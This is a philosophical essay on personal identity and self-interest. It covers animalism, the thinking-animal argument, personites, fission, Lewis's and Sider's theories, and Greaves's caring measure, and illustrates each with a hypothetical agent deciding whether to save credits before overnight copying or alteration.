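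Suppose the laboratory plans to scan and destroy the agent overnight and build one replica of it in Room 14. An agent whose selfish goal follows the Wide version should save its credits, while one whose goal follows the Narrow version should buy dinner, even if both are entirely selfish and agree about everything the machine does.

### A night that replaces every aim

If a selfish goal uses psychological continuity as its tracing relation, it gives a weight of 1 to later stages that are continuous with tonight's agent and 0 to all others. (The weight could instead be proportional to connectedness.) The beneficiary is whoever inherits enough of the agent's memories, intentions and character. Memories and aims usually both last through the night, so the agent seldom has to decide how much each one matters.

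The decision becomes unavoidable if the laboratory replaces all the agent's aims but keeps all its memories. Suppose that of the 900 connections that hold over a normal night, 750 are memories or beliefs and 150 are aims, meaning desires, intentions and traits of character. The table compares this alteration with the opposite one, which keeps the aims but erases every memory and belief. It treats half the normal total as a strict cut-off, although Parfit says only that half is enough.

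| How the test weighs the connections | Memories kept, aims replaced | Aims kept, memories lost |
|---|---|---|
| Only memories and beliefs count | Passes | Fails |
| Every connection counts equally | Passes (750 of 900) | Fails (150 of 900) |
| Each aim counts as much as ten memories | Fails (750 of 2,250) | Passes (1,500 of 2,250) |
| At least half of each kind must remain | Fails | Fails |

In general, if there are *M* memories and *A* aims, and each aim counts as much as *w* memories, the waker with the old memories passes when *M* ≥ *wA*. Here, that waker fails if each aim counts for more than five memories.

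As before, dinner tonight is worth 4 units of welfare to the agent, and the credits would be worth 6 to the waker, which this time would spend them on whatever it enjoys after waking. If the agent uses either test in the top two rows, it should leave the credits to a waker that has the agent's old memories but new aims, and if it uses either of the other tests, it should go out to dinner.

Parfit defines strong connectedness by the number of connections, without weighting them, which favours memory if memories greatly outnumber aims. But he also suggests that continuities other than memory might be enough to preserve a person through complete amnesia, and says he would rather suffer amnesia than have surgery that gave him "a quite different and obnoxious character". That preference might be a reason to give aims more weight, but it is a weak one, since a person could dread the surgery because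 he expects to survive it and be obnoxious for the rest of his life.

On the Narrow version, the cause of a change also matters. Parfit holds that character is continuous through even a radical change if the change has a normal cause, such as growing older, responding naturally to an experience, or setting out to change oneself. It is not continuous if somebody produces radical and unwanted changes by tampering with the brain. So an agent that loses its taste for concerts over a year of thinking about what matters keeps this continuity, but one that the laboratory alters against its will does not. Whether the altered agent survives then depends on whether its memories, which still have their normal cause, are enough.

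Even a sincere and well-considered change of values weakens the connection to one's past self. A desire connects two stages of a person only if the later stage still has it. Someone who wanted fame at twenty and finds it ridiculous at fifty has lost that connection, though they may have kept thousands of others.

Continuity gives little protection against this sort of loss if it happens slowly. Suppose the laboratory replaces 15 of the agent's 150 original aims each night for ten nights. Even if each aim counts as much as ten memories, at least 2,100 of the normal 2,250 connections remain each morning, far above the cut-off of 1,125. The agent therefore stays continuous with itself throughout, though it ends with none of its original aims. If the laboratory replaced all the aims in one night, the same test would count the agent that woke as somebody else. An agent that cares about who inherits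 its aims will find this distinction odd, because none of those aims survive in either case. It may do better to identify its future self by direct connections to its present self than by a chain of connections from one day to the next.

### What an agent wants and who it will be

Desires are among the connections, so what the agent wants tonight helps determine which later being is its future self. Suppose a music lover and a chess player both spend the night in the laboratory, which preserves their memories but ensures that each wakes up with the aims of a devoted chess player. This replaces all the music lover's aims and leaves the chess player's unchanged. On a test that weighs aims heavily, the chess player wakes up as itself, while the music lover is replaced by someone who remembers liking music. The two who wake up have the same aims, so the results differ because of what the agents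 wanted the evening before.

This doesn't let an agent survive just by wanting to. Its wish that the waker count as its future self is at most one more desire, and it connects the agent to the waker only if the waker still has it. The waker will probably want its own future to go well, as most agents do, but that desire links it to tonight's agent only if it has the desire because tonight's agent had it. If the laboratory installed the desire afresh, it is no more a link than a stranger's similar desire.

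The choice of test also affects what a selfish agent should be willing to sell. Suppose the laboratory offers the agent another 100 credits for permission to replace all of the agent's aims overnight. An agent that traces itself by memory could accept and expect to enjoy the money, even though its tastes would have changed. An agent that traces itself mainly by its aims would expect the money to go to somebody else, so it would have a selfish reason to refuse even if it didn't think its present aims were better than the new ones.

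## Animalism and the question of which thinker "I" refers to

An agent that traces itself by its memories or its aims assumes that something about its mind determines who wakes up. When the prince's soul entered the cobbler's body, the neighbours instead followed the living human animal, which Locke called the "man". Animalists hold that you are identical to the animal. If they are right, and the agent with the 100 credits is a human being, the laboratory could replace all its memories and aims overnight and the same agent would still wake up.

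### What animalism claims

Olson (2003), in *An Argument for Animalism*, states animalism as the claim that you are numerically identical to a certain human organism. He contrasts this with the constitution view, on which you and the animal are two things made of the same matter. Many philosophers think a statue and its clay are related in this way, since squashing the clay destroys the statue but only deforms the lump. *Big-Tent Metaphysics*, a reply to Olson, defends a constitution view on which its author is essentially a person and only contingently an animal.

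Animalism doesn't imply that all persons are animals. Olson leaves open whether there could be inorganic people, so the view gives no persistence criterion for a machine with 100 credits. Animalism also doesn't imply that all human animals are persons. If being a person requires reason and self-consciousness, a patient in a persistent vegetative state isn't one. But if you are an animal and that animal becomes such a patient, the patient is still you, though you have stopped being a person, much as you might stop being a philosopher.

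Animalism gives a persistence criterion only when combined with a claim about how animals persist. Olson thinks they persist through biological continuity, and that mental continuity of any kind is neither necessary nor sufficient. It isn't necessary because every human animal starts out as an embryo that can't think, and some end up unable to think. The criterion rules out several kinds of survival that psychological theories allow. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Animalism and Personal Identity* (2021), we couldn't move into a virtual reality by uploading our minds or get new bodies through brain transplants. Parfit's traveller wouldn't reach Mars either, however reliable the machine, because the animal on Earth is dead. In Williams's exchange story, A should ask for the torture to go to B's body, because the animal that is A stays where it was.

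### The thinking-animal argument

Olson finds his main argument already implicit in earlier work, including that of the British philosopher Paul Snowdon. It runs as follows:

1. There is a human animal sitting in your chair.
2. Any human animal sitting in your chair is thinking.
3. Anything that is thinking and sitting in your chair is you.
4. So there is a human animal that is you.

The argument is valid. The animal in line 1 is thinking (line 2), so it is you (line 3). Anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise.

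Rejecting line 1 means denying that there are any human animals. Idealists deny this because they think there are no material objects. Anyone who thinks that nothing can survive the loss of a part must deny it too, since organisms lose particles all the time. But few opponents of animalism want to go that far, and those who did would have trouble saying what we are instead. They could not say, for example, that each of us is constituted by an animal.

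Someone who rejects line 2 has to explain why an animal with a healthy human brain and a long education can't use that brain to think. If it can't, presumably no animal can think, and dogs are no more sentient than trees. Sydney Shoemaker argues that mental states have characteristic causes and effects, which require whatever has the states to persist by psychological continuity. He concludes that organisms, which don't persist that way, have no mental states. Parfit came to hold a different view, that you are only the part of a human being that, strictly speaking, does the thinking. Olson (2015) criticises Parfit's view.

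Anyone who accepts that there is a thinking animal in your chair but denies that you are that animal has to reject line 3 and accept that there are two thinkers in the chair. Lewis suggests that for everyday purposes we count things as one when they are so closely related. On this way of counting, Olson isn't lying when he declares on a copyright form that he is the sole author of an essay, even if an animal wrote it too, and his wife isn't a bigamist. Olson accepts that this might reconcile the view with what people ordinarily say, but still finds it hard to believe.

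Some critics also turn the argument against animalists by claiming that each human animal coincides with a thinking body that is not an animal, which would be an equally good reason to think that we are not animals. Olson (2004), in *Animalism and the Corpse Problem*, replies that their argument fails for reasons that don't affect his own. Another objection starts from the fact that an animal has no precise boundary, so many collections of particles in your chair, differing by an atom or two, seem equally well qualified to be a thinking animal. *Too Many Animals, Too Many Thinkers* argues that, because of this puzzle, either animalists' most successful argument can't support animalism or animalism is false.

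### Two thinkers and one "I"

If a person and an animal are both thinking in your chair, you ought to wonder which one you are. You may be sure that you are the person, but the animal has all the same reasons to think that *it* is the person, and it is wrong. Olson concludes that even if you were the person, you could never have any reason to believe it. Brueckner and Buford reply in *Thinking Animals and Epistemology* that his argument rests on an implausible premise about knowledge.

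This problem concerns reference as well as knowledge. Kaplan's rule makes "I" refer to the agent of the context, which works well as long as there is only one agent. Noonan (2001), in *Animalism versus Lockeanism*, credits Snowdon with bringing out the difficulty. The thought "I am an animal" might be true because the animal thinks it, false because the person thinks it, or ambiguous because both do.

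Noonan's answer, in *The Thinking Animal Problem and Person Pronoun Revisionism*, is that the animal can think "I" without referring to itself. He derives this from four claims. First, persons are by definition the things that thinkers refer to in the first person. Second, according to the psychological theory, all persons persist by psychological continuity. Third, some normal adult human animals don't persist this way, because they were once foetuses with no mental life. Fourth, normal adult human animals have true thoughts containing "I". Such a thought must be about something, and by definition that thing is a person, so it can't be the animal and must be the person who shares the animal's thoughts.

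So when either the animal or the person thinks "I am a person", the thought is about the person, and it is true. Noonan argues that both understand the thought and know it to be true. The animal thereby knows of the person that he is a person, and the person knows this of himself. To think about itself, the animal has to use a description, such as "the human animal in this chair".

Olson objects that a creature with all your mental abilities is a person in any ordinary sense. Noonan replies that in this debate "person" just means an object of first-person reference. It may still seem mysterious that an animal with all the person's mental abilities can't refer to itself as "I". Noonan compares the animal to Miss Jones, who never marries. Nobody can ever truly call her a bride, although nothing about her present abilities prevents it. Similarly, whether something persists by psychological continuity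 depends on its past and future, so its present thoughts can't guarantee that it does, however sophisticated they are.

The comparison explains how the animal could lack the ability, but not why "I" should be restricted to things with one kind of history. We can call all sorts of things red or heavy without asking how they persist. Noonan thinks it is a very good question why "I" should be different, and his only answer is that we would go where our brains went in a transplant. The psychological theory depends on the same intuition, so his account of "I" can't independently support it. In 2001 he also conceded that the proposal is implausible and asked readers not to take him for an enthusiastic defender of it. *Thinking Animals and the Reference of ‘I’* (2002) judges this kind of solution at best partly successful.

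The proposal also has an odd consequence for selfish goals. Suppose the animal in Room 12 thinks "I want to hear the concert". If its "I" refers to the person, it wants the person to hear the concert, so its goal is to benefit someone else, however selfish the animal may feel. *Animals, Persons and Bioethics* raises a similar objection about medical decisions. On Noonan's account, the human animal could not give informed consent or write an advance directive for itself, even though the surgeon operates on the animal.

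### Moving the cerebrum

The main argument against animalism uses a transplant of the cerebrum, the upper part of the brain, on which thought and memory depend. If surgeons put your cerebrum into another head, whoever wakes up with it will remember your life and think that she is you, and most people agree with her. But the operation doesn't move an animal, because a detached cerebrum is no more an organism than a detached liver is. The original animal may still be breathing, because the surgeons didn't remove its lower brain. A thing can't be separated from itself, so if you went with the cerebrum and the animal stayed, you and the animal were never the same thing.

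Animalists have to deny that you would go with your cerebrum if it were transplanted. Noonan argues that this is harder than it looks, because the intuition that you would isn't confined to human beings. Snowdon had claimed that we aren't inclined to think a non-human animal goes where its brain goes. Noonan thinks we are just as inclined to think so about dogs, and that this can't come from a special concept of a person. He also asks what happens if surgeons remove Brown's cerebrum, keep it conscious in a vat for a while, and then put it into Robinson's empty skull. An animalist who rejects the intuition has to say that there is no animal in the vat. So either nobody is conscious there, which is hard to believe, or the vat contains a conscious being that isn't an animal. If this being was inside Brown all along, there were two thinkers in Brown's chair. If it came into being in the vat,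 it either stops existing when the cerebrum enters Robinson's skull or goes on existing there alongside the animal.

Olson tries to explain why the intuition is so strong even though it is mistaken. Being mentally just like someone is strong evidence of being that person. If something physical has sustained the same mental life without a break, the evidence is conclusive in practice, because nobody has had such a transplant. We also care much more about who inherits somebody's mind than about which animal is which, so we easily assume the heir is the same individual. He also thinks the way we treat real cases favours animalism. The relatives of a man in a vegetative state may feel that his life has lost its value, but they don't usually think the body in the bed was never him. Parents looking at an ultrasound picture believe they are seeing someone who will later go to school.

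On Olson's explanation, you might have every reason to care about the person who gets your cerebrum, even though that person is somebody else. Noonan points out that animalists then need Parfit's thesis that identity is not what matters in survival, and he doubts that anyone has a good argument for it. If he is right, animalists cannot satisfactorily explain the intuition away. But it is also hard to believe that two thinkers are sitting in your chair, and Olson asks readers to judge which is less likely to be true.

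### What a selfish patient should buy

Suppose that tonight surgeons will move the agent's cerebrum from Room 12 into an empty skull in Room 14. The patient left in Room 12 will go on breathing but will never be conscious again. Whoever wakes up in Room 14 will have the agent's memories and its taste for music. As before, dinner tonight is worth 4 units of welfare, and a concert tomorrow is worth 6 to someone who can hear it. Assume that nothing can go well or badly for a permanently unconscious patient.

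| The agent's view | Where it expects to be tomorrow | Weight on the patient in Room 12 | Weight on the recipient in Room 14 | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animalist, concerned only for itself | Room 12 | 1 | 0 | Dinner |
| Psychological theorist, concerned only for itself | Room 14 | 0 | 1 | Concert |
| Animalist whose concern follows its psychology | Room 12 | 0 | 1 | Concert |

The animalist that cares only about itself gives full weight to the unconscious patient, but it can't buy anything that would make the patient's tomorrow better. It therefore behaves like an agent that expects to die. Its belief that it will survive would affect its choice in only two cases. If it valued existence for its own sake, it might pay for life support, and if the patient could still feel pain, it should pay for painkillers.

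The two agents that buy the concert disagree about who will hear it. The psychological theorist thinks it is treating itself, while the animalist thinks it is providing for someone else, for whom it has the sort of concern people usually reserve for themselves. Some would call the animalist's goal selfish because it has the same structure and effects as the psychological theorist's, and others would call it generous because the beneficiary is someone else. An observer who saw only their purchases couldn't tell the two agents apart.

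### Sacrifices for somebody else's future

The animal is one of many candidates for an extra thinker in the chair. On Lewis's view, a person is made up of stages at different times. A shorter run of the same stages, for example from last Tuesday until midnight tonight, is also an object, and while it exists it has all the person's thoughts and sensations. Mark Johnston calls these shorter-lived objects *personites*. If time is continuous, each of us coincides at any moment with infinitely many of them.

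Johnston and Olson argue that if personites exist, ordinary prudence is morally suspect. *Are Personites a Problem for Endurantists?* gives the example of someone who visits the dentist today for the sake of their teeth. A personite that ends tonight feels the drill but never gets the benefit. The same objection applies to learning a difficult language before a trip, and it gives some support to a child's complaint that homework isn't fair. The argument relies on the principle that a sentient being doesn't lose its claim to moral consideration because of its relation to something else, so being part of a person's life should not disqualify a personite.

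The agent with the credits commits the same apparent wrong whenever it saves. If it skips dinner, it loses 4 units tonight and gains 6 tomorrow. The person gains 2 overall, but the personite that ends at midnight loses 4 and gains nothing.

One reply is that the personite wanted this. *Johnston's Puzzle about Personites* considers a bystander who shoves Mark out of the way of a car. Some of Mark's personites get badly scraped and end before they can benefit, but they care about Mark's survival as much as he does, so the bystander gives them something they very much want. The personite that skips dinner likewise shares the agent's wish, "I want to hear the concert". The concert fulfils that wish if the personite's "I" refers to the person, as Noonan would have it, but not if it refers to the personite, which has given up its last dinner and will end before the concert.

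Philosophers who think that the whole person is present at each moment can deny that personites exist. Johnston argues that they can't do so consistently if they think identity over time consists in bodily or psychological continuity. He reasons that another community could, without error, use a concept like "person" with stricter conditions for survival, so the shorter-lived things it talked about would exist too. *Are Personites a Problem for Endurantists?* replies that we could also say without error that the Grote Professor at University College London did not exist between 1982 and 1988, was Canadian in the early 1990s and was later British. There would still be no extra thinking being who vanished for six years and changed nationality. We might just be talking about a sequence of people and the periods in which they held the chair. This seems a good answer to the argument from language,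 but it doesn't help anyone who, like Lewis, already believes that people are made up of stages.

In *Stage Theory and the Personite Problem*, Kaiserman argues that stage theorists can avoid the problem by identifying a person with a single stage instead of a long series of stages. But the present stage still has an interest in what happens to some later stages, and something has to determine which ones.

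### Whether self-concern picks out the person

Register (2023), in *How to Explain the Importance of Persons*, accepts that personites exist and can think, but denies that they have interests of their own that we must take into account. Mental abilities can't explain why persons matter and personites don't, because personites have them too. So Register looks for a feature that coinciding objects need not share, as a statue is a work of art but its clay is not. He proposes that a person is the object of a pattern of *self-concern*, a set of attitudes and dispositions that are directed at one particular being and give value to what happens to it.

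He describes several attitudes that help set the boundaries of this being. When you stub your toe, the pain and the urge to protect the toe make it part of what you care about. Nervousness about next week's speech extends your concern to the person who will give it, and anger at an old insult extends it to the person who was insulted at the party. Your reaction to the thought of becoming a parent shows that you are not concerned with some fragile object that could never become a parent.

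These attitudes also connect a person's present to their past and future. If *x* is self-concerned at one time about *y*'s condition at another time, Register counts *y* as a *counterpart* of *x*, and *x*'s interests extend to *y*. The saver doesn't dread midnight as an ending, and it looks forward to tomorrow's concert. So its self-concern is not directed at the personite that ends at midnight, and on Register's account skipping dinner wrongs nobody.

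Johnston replies that we could introduce a word, "wehere", by which all the personites present could refer to themselves, and that it would be unfair to ignore them just because English lacks it. Register agrees that a word makes no moral difference, but argues that a new word wouldn't give anyone new fears and hopes. A human mind can't both dread dying tonight and look forward to a holiday next month, so it can't have a separate pattern of self-concern for each personite. He grants that if someone could build a mind with many such patterns, it would contain many beings whose interests might conflict.

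Johnston also argues that any personite could have a duplicate, a person exactly like it in all intrinsic respects. In the saver's case, the duplicate would be someone who skips dinner, looks forward to a concert and dies without warning at midnight. That person obviously matters morally, so Johnston concludes that the personite does too. Register answers that duplicates can differ in moral status, just as a lump of clay might be exactly like a statue without being one. This is the hardest part of Register's account to accept, because the personite and the person who dies feel the same hunger and have the same hopes. A reader who thinks that suffering matters whoever has it will want to know why a difference like that between clay and statue should matter so much.

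The account does treat some disputes between animalists and psychological theorists plausibly. Register thinks his present self-concern could extend to a future in which severe brain damage had left him with none. Other people might feel no self-concern for such a patient. In one example, a man cares now about himself at 60 but not about what happens after he develops severe dementia. At 60, however, he will care about the patient with dementia. Register accepts that there may then be two morally important beings at 60, only one of whom would survive the dementia. So whether an agent's interests extend to a patient like the one in Room 12 could depend partly on the agent.

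That makes it harder to criticise an agent for neglecting its future. Suppose a spendthrift spends money on dinner tonight and feels nothing for whoever wakes up tomorrow. If only tonight's attitudes count, the waker isn't the spendthrift's counterpart, and the dinner wasn't imprudent. Register doubts that human beings can be so indifferent. He also offers an optional principle, *openness*, on which later attitudes help determine whom an earlier self is concerned about. If the waker looks back on last night as its own and is annoyed about the money, the spendthrift's self-concern includes the waker.

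But someone can have a backward-looking attitude toward the wrong person's past. Suppose surgeons copied Paul's memories of Venice into Jane's brain without telling her, and she winced when she remembered an embarrassing dinner there. By openness, her wince would bring her within Paul's self-concern, so he would have had a selfish reason to save money for a woman he had never met. Register allows that there can be reasons to reject openness in particular cases, but to reject it here, Register would need to explain why Jane is wrong to take the dinner personally. The obvious explanation is that she wasn't the person at the dinner.

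## Fission: one agent now, two successors later

Paul seems to have no selfish reason to save for Jane, but Parfit argues that this can't be because she isn't Paul, since a person could have every ordinary reason for self-concern about somebody numerically distinct from them. His argument uses *fission*, in which one person divides into two successors who each continue that person and have an equally good claim to be them. The agent with the 100 credits faces fission if the laboratory copies it overnight and two agents wake up.

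### A double success

Parfit introduces the case by first describing an operation with only one survivor. Some people have lost the use of half their brain through a stroke or an injury and survived with little psychological change. Suppose that either half of my brain could support an ordinary mental life. In the Single Case, surgeons destroy one half and move the other into the empty skull of a body just like mine. If I could survive a whole-brain transplant, and could survive with half a brain, it would be unreasonable to deny that I survive this operation. In the Double Case, the operation with the green and red rooms, the surgeons transplant both halves. Both people who wake up have my character and seem to remember my life.

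Parfit's *Personal Identity* (1971) takes the operation from the philosopher David Wiggins and considers three answers to what happens to me. If I don't survive, the success of the second transplant must have stopped me from surviving through the first, and Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" If I survive as only one of the two people, something must make me that one, but I am related to both in exactly the same way. If I survive as both, two different people are each identical to me, which is impossible because they would then be identical to each other.

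Someone could avoid the contradiction by counting the two as one person with two bodies and a divided mind. Parfit rejects this view, though he doesn't think it is absurd. He imagines being able to disconnect the halves of his brain at will during a maths exam, working on a different calculation with each hand, and then reuniting his mind to copy out the better answer. He would be a single person throughout. But in the exam he has only one body, and his mind is divided for only a few minutes. The two people who wake after the operation could live at opposite ends of the earth and might not recognise each other if they met, so Parfit thinks it would be intolerable to deny that they are two people.

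He draws a conclusion about what matters in survival, meaning whatever gives us a reason for special concern about our own future. The argument runs as follows:

1. In the Single Case, my relation to the person who wakes up contains what matters.
2. In the Double Case, I have intrinsically the same relation to each of the two people who wake up.
3. Whether a relation contains what matters depends only on the relation itself, and not on whether I also have it to somebody else.
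4. So my relation to each of the two people contains what matters.
5. I am not identical to each of them, because one thing cannot be identical to two.
6. So what matters can be present without identity.

Parfit (1993), in *The Indeterminacy of Identity*, points out that the argument doesn't assume that Relation R (psychological connectedness or continuity) is what matters. People who think that survival requires enough of the original brain can accept every step, because each successor has half of it. Animalists who deny that I would go with my cerebrum won't agree that I survive in the Single Case. But those who agree with Olson that I may have every reason to care about whoever gets my cerebrum already accept the conclusion.

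### Whether a rival can take away what matters

A defender of identity can accept that the Single Case contains what matters, but insist that this is only because the one person who wakes up is me. If a second person also wakes up, that is no longer true, and what matters is lost. This amounts to rejecting the third line.

Robert Nozick's *closest continuer* theory of identity fits this response. It holds that a later person is me only if their features grow out of mine in the right way and nobody else at that time continues me as closely or more closely. Nozick's example is the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis drove into exile. He imagines that three members reach Istanbul, go on meeting there, and take themselves to be the Vienna Circle because they believe all the others are dead. After the war, they learn that a larger group has been meeting in America all along.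 The existence of that group, rather than anything about the meetings in Istanbul, makes them only an offshoot. When two continuers are equally close, as in the Double Case, neither is the original.

This is a reasonable way to decide which group keeps a name, but it is harder to believe that it settles whether I have anything to look forward to. If I am about to wake up in the green room with half my brain, whether my prospect is as good as ordinary survival or as bad as death would depend on whether a surgeon down the corridor drops the other half. Parfit compares someone who regards division as death to a man who thinks the same of a drug that would double his remaining years. After a division, the extra years run side by side instead of one after another. A person can lose their identity by multiplying as well as by dying, but treating the two alike would be "to confuse nought with two",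 since death leaves no successor and division leaves two.

Parfit also describes a community in which every birth produces twins and children suffer psychological damage if they lose their only sibling. Parents there believe that it is very important for a child to have a twin. Then some triplets are born. None of them has a twin, but only because each has two siblings. It would be silly for their parents to grieve, because having at least one sibling was what mattered.

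The analogy works if having a second successor does as little harm as having a second sibling, which some people would deny. Parfit mentions that the philosopher Peter Unger would regret the "loss of focus" that division brings. My two successors would remember the same marriage and the same half-written book, and at most one of them could go home and carry on as before. That is a good reason to think division is worse than ordinary survival, but not that it is as bad as death.

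### Whether a strange case tells us about ordinary ones

Mark Johnston accepts that my relation to each successor would contain what matters, but he denies that this shows identity isn't what matters. In his view, it can be reasonable to extend self-concern to both successors in this strange case, while identity still justifies self-concern in ordinary cases. Parfit reports that Johnston relies on the claim that it would be indeterminate whether I was either successor, since we could conclude that identity isn't what matters only if I were determinately neither of them.

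Parfit agrees that it is indeterminate whether either successor would be me, and he thinks we could know everything that was going to happen without deciding the question. If we want an answer anyway, he thinks the best one is that I would be neither, since choosing one would be arbitrary, and choosing both would either violate the logic of identity or distort the concept of a person. But he doesn't see how the indeterminacy helps Johnston. If it would be terrible for me to be determinately dead, it ought to matter a good deal that I would not be determinately alive.

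This reply shows that Johnston needs to explain why, for self-concern, "neither true nor false" should count so much more like "true" than like "false". People may still be right to care about identity on ordinary nights, when it goes together with the relations that Parfit values. Johnston and Parfit disagree about why a successor deserves self-concern, but an agent that followed either of them could save for both wakers.

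### Two people all along

Lewis tried to keep both the view that identity matters and the view that Relation R matters. As Parfit describes the theory in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, where he sets it out in order to criticise it, the Double Case involves two lasting people, C₁ and C₂. They share every stage up to the operation and none afterwards, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. No single person becomes two, so nothing has to be identical to two things.

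Lewis calls the relation between stages of one lasting person the *I-relation*, and claims that stages are I-related exactly when they are R-related. Tonight's shared stage is R-related to a later stage in the green room, and both belong to C₁. It is also R-related to a later stage in the red room, and both belong to C₂. If this is right, wanting later stages that are R-related to this one amounts to wanting later stages of the same person.

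On Lewis's view, two people are lying in the patient's bed before the operation. The nurse can still truthfully report one patient, by Lewis's everyday way of counting, but some predictions are ambiguous. If only one of the two will win the state lottery, "The patient will win the lottery" is true of one person in the bed and false of the other. Parfit objects that the patient counts as two people tonight only because of what will happen tomorrow, as if East and West Germany had already been different nations before 1945.

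The theory also gives "I" two candidates, as with the person and the animal in your chair. Noonan's solution doesn't help, because C₁ and C₂ are both persons. They also have the same past, body and thoughts, so nothing available tonight could make "I" refer to one instead of the other.

### The successor who dies early

Parfit objects to the theory with a case in which C₁ dies soon after the operation and C₂ lives for many years. Before the operation, C₁ wants to survive. Tonight's stage is R-related to stages of C₂ decades from now, so if Relation R is what matters, C₁ has what matters in survival. Those later stages are also I-related to tonight's stage, because all of these stages belong to C₂. But C₁ and C₂ are different people, so C₂'s long life doesn't fulfill C₁'s desire to survive.

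Parfit diagnoses the trouble by separating two ways in which Relation R and identity might coincide:

- any two R-related stages both belong to some person;
- any stage R-related to one of *my* stages is a stage of *me*.

Lewis's account meets the weaker requirement, but anyone who says that identity is what matters in my survival needs the stronger one. C₂'s later stages are R-related to a stage of C₁ but are not stages of C₁.

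In his postscript, Lewis answers that C₁ could not have wanted exactly what Parfit supposes. The shared stage does the thinking for both people, so each of its thoughts belongs to both. If it had a selfish wish for C₁ to survive, C₂ would share that wish, and it would have to be selfish for C₂ too. But C₂'s wish for C₁ to survive could only be benevolent. One wish can't be both selfish and benevolent in this way, so neither person can wish for his own survival as distinct from the other's.

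According to Lewis, two people who know that they are about to divide can get no closer to the ordinary wish than "let us survive", which has a weak and a strong reading:

- weak: let at least one of us survive;
- strong: let all of us survive.

If C₁ mainly has the weak wish, it comes true even though he dies, and Lewis's reconciliation succeeds. If he mainly has the strong wish, it doesn't come true. Lewis argues against the strong reading by looking at C₂, who shares whatever wish C₁ has. C₂ lives for many years and clearly gets what people ordinarily want from survival. But the strong wish fails for both of them when C₁ dies, so it can't be the wish that expresses what they want.

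Lewis suggests that readers test themselves by considering a kind of insurance from a novel by Justin Leiber. A company records your mind from time to time, and if you have a fatal accident, it plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. On Lewis's theory, two people divide when the company makes the recording. One later dies in the accident, and the other goes on in the new body. Anyone who would be fairly well satisfied with this insurance, or who would object only to the change of body, mainly has the weak wish.

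People who don't expect to divide think "let me survive", like everyone else. Lewis holds that if they are in fact about to divide, this wish can't come true, because its "me" presupposes that only one person is thinking it. Yet C₂, at least, gets what he wanted. Lewis infers that the two must have had the weak plural wish all along, without ever articulating it, and that the rest of us have it too. He compares this wish to your present desire not to undergo a torture too fiendish for you to imagine.

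In Lewis's theory of desire *de se*, the shared stage could want to have either of these properties:

- being such that the unique lasting person of whom it is a stage survives;
- being such that some lasting person of whom it is a stage survives.

A stage that two people share can't have the first property, whatever happens to them later, but it has the second if at least one of them lives.

This is a good explanation of why C₁ can't have a private wish of his own, but it doesn't fully answer Parfit's complaint, because the weak wish would be satisfied whichever of the two people lives. Someone who has it wants there to be a later person suitably related to his present stage, and doesn't mind if he is the one who dies. Lewis admits that this is not perfectly commonsensical. The weak wish looks more like a revision of the ordinary desire to survive than a defence of it, and it is very close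 to the desire Parfit recommends.

### "I" as the name of a stage

Lewis needs the plural because he takes people to be long series of stages. Sider's *All the World's a Stage* offers a different way to resolve the conflict between Relation R and identity. On this *stage theory*, the person who thinks "I" is the present stage. "I will hear the concert" is true if the present stage has a later counterpart that hears it. A counterpart is a stage connected to this one by the right relation, such as psychological continuity.

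If two agents will wake up, tonight's stage has a counterpart in each room. It can truly think "I will wake up in Room 12" and also "I will wake up in Room 14". It can't truly think "I will be in both rooms at once", because no single counterpart will be. Only one thinker is in the bed tonight, so "I" has a clear referent, and the wish "let me survive" can be singular. If one successor dies within a week, the wish still comes true, because the other successor is just as much a counterpart of tonight's stage.

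Stage theory gives the same verdicts as Lewis's weak wish, and differs from his theory mainly over what "I" names. It handles the wish more naturally but gives the wrong number when we count people over time. If every stage is a person, and one patient stays in Room 12 for a week, then an enormous number of people have slept there. To count people over a period, a stage theorist has to count whole lives instead of stages.

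The other apparent problem with stage theory is that tomorrow's concert-goer is, strictly speaking, a different thing from tonight's saver. In *A Discriminative Ontology for Future Selves*, Odorčák (2021) raises this worry against any theory that joins the parts of a life by continuity, since one part's interest in another's future looks like a derivative sort of self-concern. He argues that philosophers who hold that the whole person is present at each moment are no better off, because on their view a person must keep exactly the same properties to persist, so the changes that people care about in their own future belong to the moments instead of the person. These philosophers would surely deny that persisting requires this, so his argument that they are no better off is weak. A stage theorist can answer the worry more directly by saying that for me to be at tomorrow's concert is simply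 for me to have a counterpart there, so no less derivative form of self-concern was ever available.

### How much weight each successor gets

Even if both successors deserve self-concern, the agent still has to decide how much to give each of them. Hilary Greaves proposed a rule in 2004 for a problem in physics. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of reality, and the observer has a successor in every branch. An observer who knows all this has no uncertainty about which result will occur, and so can't weigh the results by how likely they are. Greaves suggests weighing them by how much the observer cares about each successor instead. This *caring measure* gives each successor *i* a weight *c(i)* of at least 0, and the weights add up to 1. The value of an action is then

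**V = Σ c(i) × u(i),**

where *u(i)* is how well things go for successor *i*. If a successor divides again, its own successors split its weight between them, so the total never grows. The calculation is the same as for a gamble, although nobody is gambling. In the quantum case, Greaves argues that the weights should match the numbers that physicists ordinarily treat as probabilities. When the laboratory makes two exactly similar copies, the natural choice is ½ each.

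The alternative is to give each copy a weight of 1, the same as a single waker would have had. To compare the two rules, suppose every waker will have an ordinary day worth 10 units of welfare, whatever the agent buys. As before, dinner tonight adds 4 and a concert adds 6. The credits buy only one ticket, so if two agents wake, only one can go.

| What happens to the 100 credits | One waker | Two wakers, ½ each | Two wakers, 1 each |
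|---|---|---|---|
| The agent buys dinner tonight | 14 | 14 | 24 |
| The agent saves for a ticket | 16 | 13 | 26 |
| The laboratory takes them as a fee | 10 | 10 | 20 |

With weights of ½ and ½, saving is worth ½ × 16 + ½ × 10 = 13, so an agent that expects to be copied should have the dinner. The ticket counts for half as much because only half of the agent's concern goes to the successor who will use it. If the laboratory provided a second ticket, saving would be worth 16, the same as without copying. Being copied does not in itself make this agent better or worse off.

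With weights of 1 and 1, saving is worth 16 + 10 = 26, so the agent should buy the ticket. But it should also be eager to be copied. It would rather give the laboratory all its credits and have two successors with ordinary days, worth 20, than keep the credits and have one successor with a concert, worth 16. Copying benefits it by 10 units even though neither successor has a better day than a single waker would. With *n* copies, an ordinary day is worth 10*n*, so the benefit has no limit. If the days were miserable, each extra copy would be a further harm.

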